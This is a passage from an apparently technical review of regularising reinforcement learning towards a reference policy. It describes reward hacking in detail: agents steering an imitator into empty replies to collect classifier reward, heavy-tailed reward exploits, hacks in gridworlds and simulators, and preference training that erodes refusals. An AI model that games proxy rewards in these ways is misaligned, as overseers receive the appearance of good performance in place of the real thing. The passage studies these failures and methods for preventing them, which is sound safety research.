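When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the unmodified model, the agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student often replied with nothing too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the agents could collect many of these scores in one conversation. They switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silent exchanges, the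 unmodified model also predicted silence, so continuing added very little divergence. The agents allowed 10 nats could not do this fully within their limit, but they used most of it to move towards silence.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts without knowing the reward. The table shows how often it favoured the policy with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
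|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Unmodified model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The results come from three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and three with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run because its agent had learned to collect much less reward than the others. The table therefore covers only runs in which optimisation succeeded, and it probably overstates the average harm across all attempts at 10 nats.

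They also doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies became more frequent for the 20-nat agents and stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agents. Switching to silence uses some of the budget, but an agent can then stay silent for as long as the conversation lasts.

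The experiment gives good support to the claim that an agent can, with only a small regularisation penalty, steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce. The argument that real teachers would almost never behave this way is informal. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 such conversations in the training data would contain a teacher who keeps silent, but they did not count such cases. They also did not test an unprecedented event, since the conversations started normally and the agent created the unusual situation itself. They acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment does not confirm that near-optimal policies are simple in general. Nobody appears to have published a replication with a newer model.

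In the LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. A silent teacher might look ordinary token by token but odd in summary. But a summary depends only on the text, so if the same imitator supplies the reference for both, the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between whole conversations. An agent that stays within a 10-nat limit on the whole conversation would automatically meet a 10-nat limit on summaries. The suggestion could still help if the limit on summaries were much tighter, or if a separate model supplied the reference for summaries.

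### Does the theory depend on an unrealistic imitator?

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and no driving clone or language model implements it. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. But they argue that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it may also appear in real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

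That reply makes the mechanism plausible but gives little information about its size. The limit on the divergence doesn't grow with the data, but it can still be large. If the search program and the switch took 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the limit would be 693 nats. The experiment allowed only 10 or 20 nats, so the theorem does not imply that an agent limited to that range could follow a near-optimal policy. The theorem matters more when designers set a fixed penalty per nat and the agent runs for a long time. With a penalty of one point per nat, an agent that gains one extra point per step offsets the 693-point penalty after 693 steps and has a net gain from then on.

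The argument also applies only if the imitator learns from the history. Mixtral conditions on the whole transcript, so earlier silences make later ones more likely. A driving clone that conditions only on the current state cannot update in this way. If it gives hard acceleration a probability of 0.001 in every state, a policy that always accelerates hard accumulates 6.9 nats of KL divergence per step, or 6,900 nats over 1,000 steps. A clone that uses only the current state can still be too permissive if the acceleration leads to states where its predictions become vague, but that depends on how its network extrapolates, which the theorem does not cover.

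The objection is therefore strongest against using the theorem to predict what a particular robot will do. It is weaker against the simpler point that an imitator cannot rule out behaviour its data never tested. That point requires no assumption about program length, and the silent teacher example shows that an ordinary training algorithm can exploit this inability.

### When the reference is falsely certain

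A neural network does not necessarily become less certain on inputs far from its training data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied the common case where the clone outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, whose mean and standard deviation depend on the state. Training fits the network to the expert's actions in the demonstrated states but does not constrain the standard deviation elsewhere. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the standard deviation was small along the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, so the clone was most certain where it had no data.

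For bell curves, the standard penalty in each state is

KL(π, π_ref) = log(σ_ref/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_ref)²) / (2σ_ref²) − ½

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the new policy and μ_ref and σ_ref are those of the reference. The reference's variance, σ_ref², is in the denominator, so the penalty grows rapidly as the clone becomes more certain. In the table, the new policy's mean steering angle is one degree away from the clone's, and its own standard deviation is one degree.

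| Clone's standard deviation | KL (nats) | Pull on an action one degree away (nats per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1° | 97 | 100 |
| 0.01° | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The last column is the gradient of the clone's log-probability, (a − μ_ref)/σ_ref², which enters the new policy's update directly. Rudner and colleagues prove that this update grows without limit as the variance goes to zero. If the clone predicts a straight wheel with near-zero variance during a skid, the pull towards straight can overwhelm any information in the Q-values about how to steer out.

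One experiment isolated the effect of variance by taking a reference policy with a fixed mean that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and giving it one of three constant variances. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalties and gradients grew sharply, and the returns of the new policies collapsed or improved more slowly. With even smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

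Simple fixes did not solve the problem. Setting a minimum variance prevents infinite penalties, but the clone's variance is still as low in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones, so the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards poor actions. Rewarding higher variance during cloning produced isolated patches of high variance away from the data. Ensembles also had too little variance in places. A heavier-tailed distribution than a Gaussian reduced the growth of the gradients but still performed badly.

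Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an action from the demonstrations in similar states. When there are no similar states, its uncertainty returns to a wide default. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the expert near the demonstrations and leaves it freer elsewhere. On the door task, the new policy reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of practice, while AWAC, a leading method at the time, needed about four times as many. The best evidence that uncertainty caused the improvement comes from a comparison in which all the references had the same mean action and differed only in how they estimated uncertainty. The Gaussian process led to nearly 100% success, while groups of networks and other neural methods led to at most 20%.

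The main drawback was slower training. On a running task, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 demonstrated steps, and 47 seconds with 15,000. The tests used at most 15,000 steps and compact numerical states, and Rudner and colleagues left camera images to future work. Recent driving research often divides actions into a fixed list of options instead of a bell curve. This removes the variance from the formula, but a network can still assign almost all its probability to one wrong option.

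These experiments involved online practice, so the policy visited unfamiliar states during training and the penalty applied there. A purely offline method that computes its penalty only in logged states may never produce the exploding gradients. They can still arise if the method adds simulated steps to the log, or if the policy later continues learning in the real world.

A wide default removes a harmful pull on the policy, but it also makes the reference more permissive in the same states where Cohen and colleagues worry about permissiveness. Rudner and colleagues could accept this because their policies could practise in a simulator and learn from bad actions. An offline policy cannot do that, so an uncertain reference does not solve the problem of how it should act in those states.

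### Driving agents with weak human references

Several recent driving systems train in a simulator with a penalty for departing from a reference model of human driving. They learn by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control the traffic. The penalty is meant to prevent driving styles that work among the copies but confuse people. Self-play also produces many situations that are rare in human logs, so it can test how the penalty works where the reference had little data to learn from.

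*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates the weakness of a clone on its own. It compares two policies that start near the edge of a road, where the car needs a slow and careful turn. The clone steers too little and drifts off the road, while a policy trained by self-play slows down and returns to its lane. This is a single illustrated case, but it fits the explanation that expert logs contain few such recoveries and self-play contains many.

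Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured the effect of a poor reference more systematically. They trained clones on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, then used each as the reference for a policy that practised for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The policy earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The table shows the percentage results when other road users replay recorded human movements. Success means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

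| Human data | Success, clone alone | Success, trained policy | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 24.2 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 37.1 | 96.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 53.8 | 97.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 66.6 | 97.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A reference that fails most of the time on its own can still help. With 30 minutes of data, the clone failed in 63% of tests, but the policy trained with it had a third as many at-fault collisions as the policy trained without a reference. The weakest clone reduced at-fault collisions but raised total collisions and lowered overall success. Every clone also roughly doubled the rate at which the trained policy left the road, although the rate stayed low. Poor steering by the clones near the edge could explain this increase, but Cornelisse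 and colleagues did not test this. They also leave open how sensitive the method is to clone quality.

Their penalty uses the reversed form, KL(clone, policy), which probably makes a bad reference less harmful. This form can stay finite even when the policy takes actions the clone excludes, so false certainty in the clone cannot produce the explosion that Rudner and colleagues found. The drawback is that the policy can give some probability to actions the clone would never take, so in these experiments the reward had to discourage the dangerous ones.

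In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used the standard direction with a stronger reference, a large traffic model. The model sees the whole scene, while each car's policy sees only its surroundings. They argue that, unlike a recorded trip, the model can guide the policy in self-play states that no log contains. The policies stayed realistic when the reference got worse. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with human driving, the smallest reference scored 0.64 and the policy trained with it scored 0.73, about the same as policies trained with better references.

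Removing the KL penalty for pedestrians and cyclists lowered their realism from 0.73 to 0.61, so regularising towards the reference helped. A simpler reward for actions that are likely under the reference worked less well. Combined with only a goal-reaching reward, it gave a realism score of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the KL penalty, and reduced the variety of behaviour. But the benchmark averages over whole scenes that begin in recorded situations and does not separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones, so its scores cannot confirm that the reference gives good guidance in states missing from the logs.

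In both projects, the policy could collide in the simulator, receive the penalty, and learn to disregard the reference where it was wrong. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning corrected at least some of the clone's mistakes. Offline learning has only a fixed log, so the only source of correction in states where the reference is wrong is an estimated Q-value, which is also an extrapolation.

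### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian average with a more pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

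In this example, three equally plausible models disagree about what a driver would do in an unfamiliar state.

| | Brake | Hold speed | Swerve | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.31 |

If model B is correct, the driver would never swerve. The average of the models still gives swerving a probability of 0.07, so a policy could swerve with certainty for a penalty of only 2.7 nats. With the pessimistic imitator as the reference, the penalty for swerving is infinite. In a familiar state the models would agree, so the imitator would almost never query the driver.

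The guarantee follows directly from taking the minimum. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Its probabilities are in the denominator of the KL divergence, so for any new policy

KL(policy, pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy, demonstrator)

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator, even in situations new to both. This guarantee does not hold for the Bayesian imitator. The earlier results about small divergences still apply, so a policy this close to the demonstrator can still lose much of the reward.

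The imitator ranks the models by weight and lists a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. A smaller α is safer but keeps more models on the list, so the models disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often.

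Requests become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is finite. Requests can still continue forever. For example, θₜ = 1/√t satisfies the condition and leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

A toy problem demonstrates the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 required a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average and made the other 96% or so of the recommendations itself. No client left in any of 20 runs. The theoretical limit is far too loose to predict this result. With 17 possible actions, equal starting weights and the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴, it allows the sum of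 θₜ³ to reach about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768.

The method requires a demonstrator who is always available, which a fixed log cannot provide. DAgger also uses a live demonstrator, but it can collect corrections after a drive, whereas this method must ask before the agent acts. A doctor setting tomorrow's insulin dose may have time to answer, but a driver whose car has begun to skid does not. The system could refuse to act when nobody answers, but refusing is not always safe. The guarantee also limits how good a policy can become, because it rules out excellent actions that the demonstrator would never have considered. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat better than human and not catastrophic.

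No one knows how to build the imitator for a realistic task. Computing it exactly would require tracking an enormous number of models, and the guarantee fails if none of them matches the demonstrator. An exact match is unlikely when the demonstrator is human, which is also a problem for the horizon-free guarantee for behaviour cloning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda leave approximate matches to future research, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test in their language model experiment.

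The obvious approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues see this as a possible first step but hesitate to recommend it where catastrophes could occur, because the networks may miss an important possibility. In experiments by Rudner and colleagues, groups of networks remained overconfident in some states far from the demonstrations, which supports that caution. If every network assigns a high probability to the same wrong action during a skid, the lowest probability is almost as high as the average, and the car will not ask for help.

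## Does closeness to the reference policy protect against a wrong reward?

Designers also use the penalty to guard against mistakes in the reward. Training usually relies on a proxy reward, which only approximates what the designers want. They hope a policy close to the reference will stay where the approximation is good. For example, a traffic authority might reward self-driving cars for raising the average speed on a motorway, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds mean shorter journeys. The cars could raise the average further by blocking the slip roads so that nobody joins. Whether a penalty prevents this depends on how large the reward's errors can get in outcomes the reference rarely produces, and on which distance the penalty measures.

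### Rare outcomes with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward of an outcome as its true utility plus an error. How much a KL penalty can protect against this error depends on the tail of the error's distribution under the reference policy, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−kx) for every positive k.

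If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can gain as much of it as it likes while its KL divergence from the reference goes to zero. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t. Let the new policy produce outcomes with a reward above t with probability c/t, and leave everything else in proportion.
2. Each of those outcomes is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward.
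3. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the reference's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to nothing as t rises.

The table applies this with c = 10 to two error distributions. The error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed case.

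| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With the light tail, a policy needs a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats from the reference policy to gain 10 points of reward. With the heavy tail, the required divergence falls towards zero, and the policy gains almost no true utility. If true utility lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits its change in the last row to 0.012. Kwa and colleagues prove that the change also vanishes for any light-tailed utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

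The exponential formula for the penalised optimum also fails here. Its normalising sum contains the average of exp(reward/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. Measuring KL between occupancy measures doesn't help, because the same construction works for them.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together under a fixed penalty weight, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence, like the one in the silent-teacher experiment. Under a cap, a policy that already exploits the reward occasionally can make its exploits more extreme, and it can make room for this under the cap by giving up quality in its ordinary answers. They support this argument with a toy model but do not prove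 it.

Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of true utility. As the penalty weight goes to zero, the expected true utility grows without limit, provided that utility has no upper limit. This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose the errors are large for mediocre answers and zero for excellent ones. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then mostly selects mediocre answers with large errors, even though no tail is heavy and the errors average zero at every level of quality.

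Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting human preferences. One was based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

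This is fairly good evidence that these two models don't have the catastrophic problem, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. It does not show that their errors are harmless, since earlier experiments found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and utility explains this, because whatever earns an undeserved high score may also make the answer worse.

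Designers can remove the heavy tail by clipping the reward to a fixed range, as is common in Atari experiments. But clipping is a mistake where extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a moderate one if both exceed the clipping limit.

### Why KL is too weak for logged preferences

In the table above, chi-squared divergence rose ten-thousandfold while KL fell towards zero. A chi-squared penalty would therefore have blocked the exploit, as it does whenever the reward error has finite variance. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) uses the same property to improve training on logged preferences.

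Each entry in such a log contains a prompt, two answers from the reference policy, and a person's choice between them. A developer can fit a reward model to the choices and then optimise a policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It rearranges the exponential formula to replace the reward with β · log(π/π_ref), then trains the policy to give preferred answers a higher value of this expression than rejected ones. Both methods are offline here because they learn from a fixed log and cannot collect choices between new answers. Each answer is treated as a single decision.

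The reward model is accurate on average over the reference's answers, but the new policy gives different ones. If e is the reward model's error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[ |e| ] ≤ √( (1 + χ²(π, π_ref)) · E_ref[ e² ] )

so the chi-squared divergence limits how much accuracy the reward model can lose when the policy changes. KL divergence gives no comparable limit. The two penalties also allow very different changes in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum can make an answer up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more likely than under the reference. With Huang and colleagues' penalty, the factor is about 11.

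They illustrate the consequences with four possible answers. In the version here, the reference policy gives answer A half the time, B and C once in 2,000 times each, and D the rest of the time. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. With 1,000 logged pairs, there is a 14% chance that the log contains neither B nor C. The learner then cannot tell which is good, and its reward model may swap their rewards. The table shows the results of such a swap. Huang and colleagues' penalty is half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence.

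| β | Probability of C, KL penalty | True reward, KL penalty | Probability of C, combined penalty | True reward, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.457 | 0.2% | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.433 | 0.3% | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.022 | 0.5% | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.000 | 2.4% | 0.488 |

The reference earns about 0.25. The best KL weight earns 0.470, but a weight a third as large earns far less than the reference. The combined penalty stays near 0.5, the best a learner can do without data on B, over a much wider range of weights.

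Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They prove that its shortfall against any other policy π\* is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ), where C = 1 + χ²(π\*, π_ref)

Here n is the number of logged pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. Comparable guarantees for DPO require data that cover every candidate policy, including the bad ones.

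The guarantee holds only if the candidate policies include the optimum under the combined penalty and people's choices follow a standard model in which each answer has a single underlying score. Its constants grow exponentially with the range of those scores. The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and a β chosen without knowing C gives a bound that grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences do not reduce to a single score, for example because people prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

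In a test of χPO, a one-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged each summary against a baseline. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO wins (%) | DPO wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

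At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO's performance collapses. Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and one small model on one task is weak evidence about larger systems, but the pattern matches what their theory predicts.

### Training that raises the wrong answer

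DPO compares the preferred answer's log-ratio with the rejected answer's, so its loss can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose a model gives the preferred and rejected answers 40% of the time each, and a third answer 20% of the time. Training could change these probabilities to 20%, 2% and 78%. The loss falls because the rejected answer's probability drops by a factor of 20 while the preferred answer's only halves, but most of the probability is now on an answer that nobody rated.

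*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and reports that it can move probability from preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. Training a model to refuse unsafe requests could therefore make refusals less likely. The risk is greatest when the two answers in a pair are similar. For example, if both are refusals with slightly different wording, lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other, and a harmful answer may gain the probability they lose.

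The proposed remedy is to measure how similar each pair's two answers are in the model's internal representations and remove the most similar pairs before training. In the experiments, this prevented the loss of refusals. The remedy changes the training data but not DPO's KL term.

The four-answer example shows the same effect. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy cuts the probability of A from 50% to 4% and nearly eliminates D, so every answer in the log becomes less likely. With the combined penalty, A rises to 99%. Huang and colleagues conclude that pessimism can reduce the problem, though their example involves extrapolation to missing answers and doesn't cover two similar refusals.

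### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Preference data for language models involve one decision per prompt. For longer tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues start by defining a reasonable proxy as one that is "r-correlated", meaning that its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. This reflects the fact that designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed meets the definition on a motorway with human drivers. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in states that the reference policy rarely visits, such as a car standing still at the top of a slip road.

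Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The threshold is clear because designers would have done better to keep the reference. A mediocre policy that still improves on the reference does not count as reward hacking.

The definition leads to a bound on the damage. We rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true).

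1. Because their correlation is r, P = r · T + √(1 − r²) · E, where E is an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with T in the reference's occupancy.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average of E to at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.
3. Substituting this limit and solving for T gives

gain in T ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

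With r = 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at χ² = 1 must raise the true reward by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25 standard deviations. The penalty can be weaker when r is higher, and it is unnecessary when r = 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no action penalty can give this kind of guarantee. The guarantee does not ensure that a policy with a positive bound exists, and they show that ensuring this is hard in general. It also requires the new policy to avoid every state-action pair that the reference never visits, since visiting even one makes χ² infinite. Designers also have to guess r, because the true reward is unknown.

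### The discriminator method and five tests

To use the bound, an algorithm needs the ratio of the two occupancy measures at each state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with their discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies apart. With enough training, its output d approaches the logarithm of the ratio. The algorithm subtracts λ · e^d / √χ² from the proxy reward at each step, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and trains the policy with PPO on the adjusted reward. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. A state that is ten times as common as under the reference policy receives ten times the penalty of one whose frequency hasn't changed.

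They tested this method in five environments:

- **Traffic:** a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is based on average speed and the true reward on total commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated epidemic. The proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- **Insulin:** the policy doses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
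- **Language model:** a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a grid. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

The table gives the true reward, with traffic and insulin in thousands. Higher is better, so −47.6 beats −72.6.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | State-action chi-squared occupancy | Trained on true reward |
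|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the insulin policy did about eight times as badly as the reference. An action KL penalty prevented this but gave no improvement, because slightly smaller doses at every step add little to the penalty. The occupancy penalty recovered about 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. For the language model, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the experiment compares only KL and chi-squared.

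Results in the other environments were more mixed. In traffic, the action penalty already achieved about 70% of the possible improvement and the occupancy penalty 84%. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only 11%. Chi-squared was also not always best. A KL penalty on how often the policy visits each state, ignoring its actions, reached −10.24 in the pandemic simulator, better than any chi-squared version. In traffic, the state-only chi-squared penalty barely improved on the reference.

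Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty weight. Finding that weight required the true reward, and designers who had it would train on it directly. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work over a wider range of weights, which matters more in practice than the best score. All the training was online, so the results are weak evidence about training from a fixed log.

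### A test that often finds no suitable weight

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether an occupancy penalty can allow the best behaviour while ruling out the hack. They compared three policies in each of four gridworlds. The frozen policy, which serves as the reference, learned in a safe version of the task without the hack and then stopped learning. The hacking policy trained on the faulty reward, and the oracle trained on the true one. With a useful penalty weight λ, the oracle must rank above both other policies.

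J is a policy's proxy return and D is its distance from the frozen policy. The oracle beats the frozen policy if the penalty weight λ is below (J_oracle − J_frozen)/D_oracle. If the hack is further away than the oracle, the oracle beats it when λ > (J_hack − J_oracle)/(D_hack − D_oracle). If the proxy returns are 10 for the frozen policy, 20 for the oracle and 50 for the hack, and the distances are 2 for the oracle and 4 for the hack, λ would have to be both below 5 and above 15, which is impossible. If the hack were at a distance of 20, any λ between 1.7 and 5 would work. The penalty can therefore make the oracle score highest only if the hack is far enough from the frozen policy relative to its proxy return.

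The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The calculation required policies with some randomness. The softmax versions favour actions with higher Q-values, and the ε-greedy versions choose a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

| Gridworld | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | ε-greedy, √χ² | ε-greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
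| Absent Supervisor | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Tomato Watering | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Rocks and Diamonds environment, each diamond in the goal area earns 1 point per step and each rock loses 1, but flipping a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. This hack yields so much more apparent reward than the intended behaviour that no regularisation weight in any run prevented the hack while still allowing the intended behaviour.

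These results suggest that a penalty probably can't deliver the best possible policy in general. They are less informative about whether it can prevent harm, since a large enough weight always keeps the frozen policy. Opryshko and colleagues scored three finished policies and did not train one with the penalty. Such training might have found another policy that improved on the frozen one without hacking, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato environment. The percentages also varied widely with the kind of randomness, from 0% to 60% in Box Moving, so they partly reflect how the test was set up.

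Opryshko and colleagues also propose a rival method. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their agent trains two copies of itself, one with that experience and one without. It scores both with its current estimate of return and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. The method performed about as well as the oracle in the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. It needs initial data free of hacks, and most of the tests used the true dynamics to compare the copies. It cannot help when the initial estimate already rewards the wrong thing, as with a racing agent that has learned to value boosts more than finishing.

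A weak reference policy is another obstacle. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward instead of keeping the policy close to the reference. An evaluator compares pairs of runs, one from the reference policy and one from the policy trained on the current reward, and their method learns a correction from the evaluator's choices. It favours lowering the rejected run's reward over raising the preferred run's, because they assume that most hacks come from rewards that are too high.

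In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments, this outperformed the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and it still matched or beat the alternatives with a randomly initialised reference. The comparison is uneven because the evaluator supplies information about the true reward that a penalty doesn't have. The evaluator was also simulated from the true reward. But the result suggests that when designers can get such feedback, improving the reward may help more than tuning the distance from the reference policy.

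### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' method trusts one proxy and penalises distance from the reference. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the return under the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. They find that worst case exactly. In the rescaled units used above, a policy's guaranteed gain is

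r · (gain in P) − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − (gain in P)² )

The new term under the square root accounts for the part of the change in occupancy that was needed to raise the proxy and so cannot also have raised the error. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier bound. At χ² = 4, the bounds are nearly equal, at −0.24 and −0.25.

Liu and colleagues also found that the original method updated its discriminator only a few times in each round and so underestimated how unusual some states were. The trained policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference never visited, where the true reward could be anything. Training the discriminator more, without changing the objective, greatly reduced those visits and improved the worst-case return. Some of the weakness in earlier results may therefore come from poor estimates of the distance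 rather than from the penalty itself.
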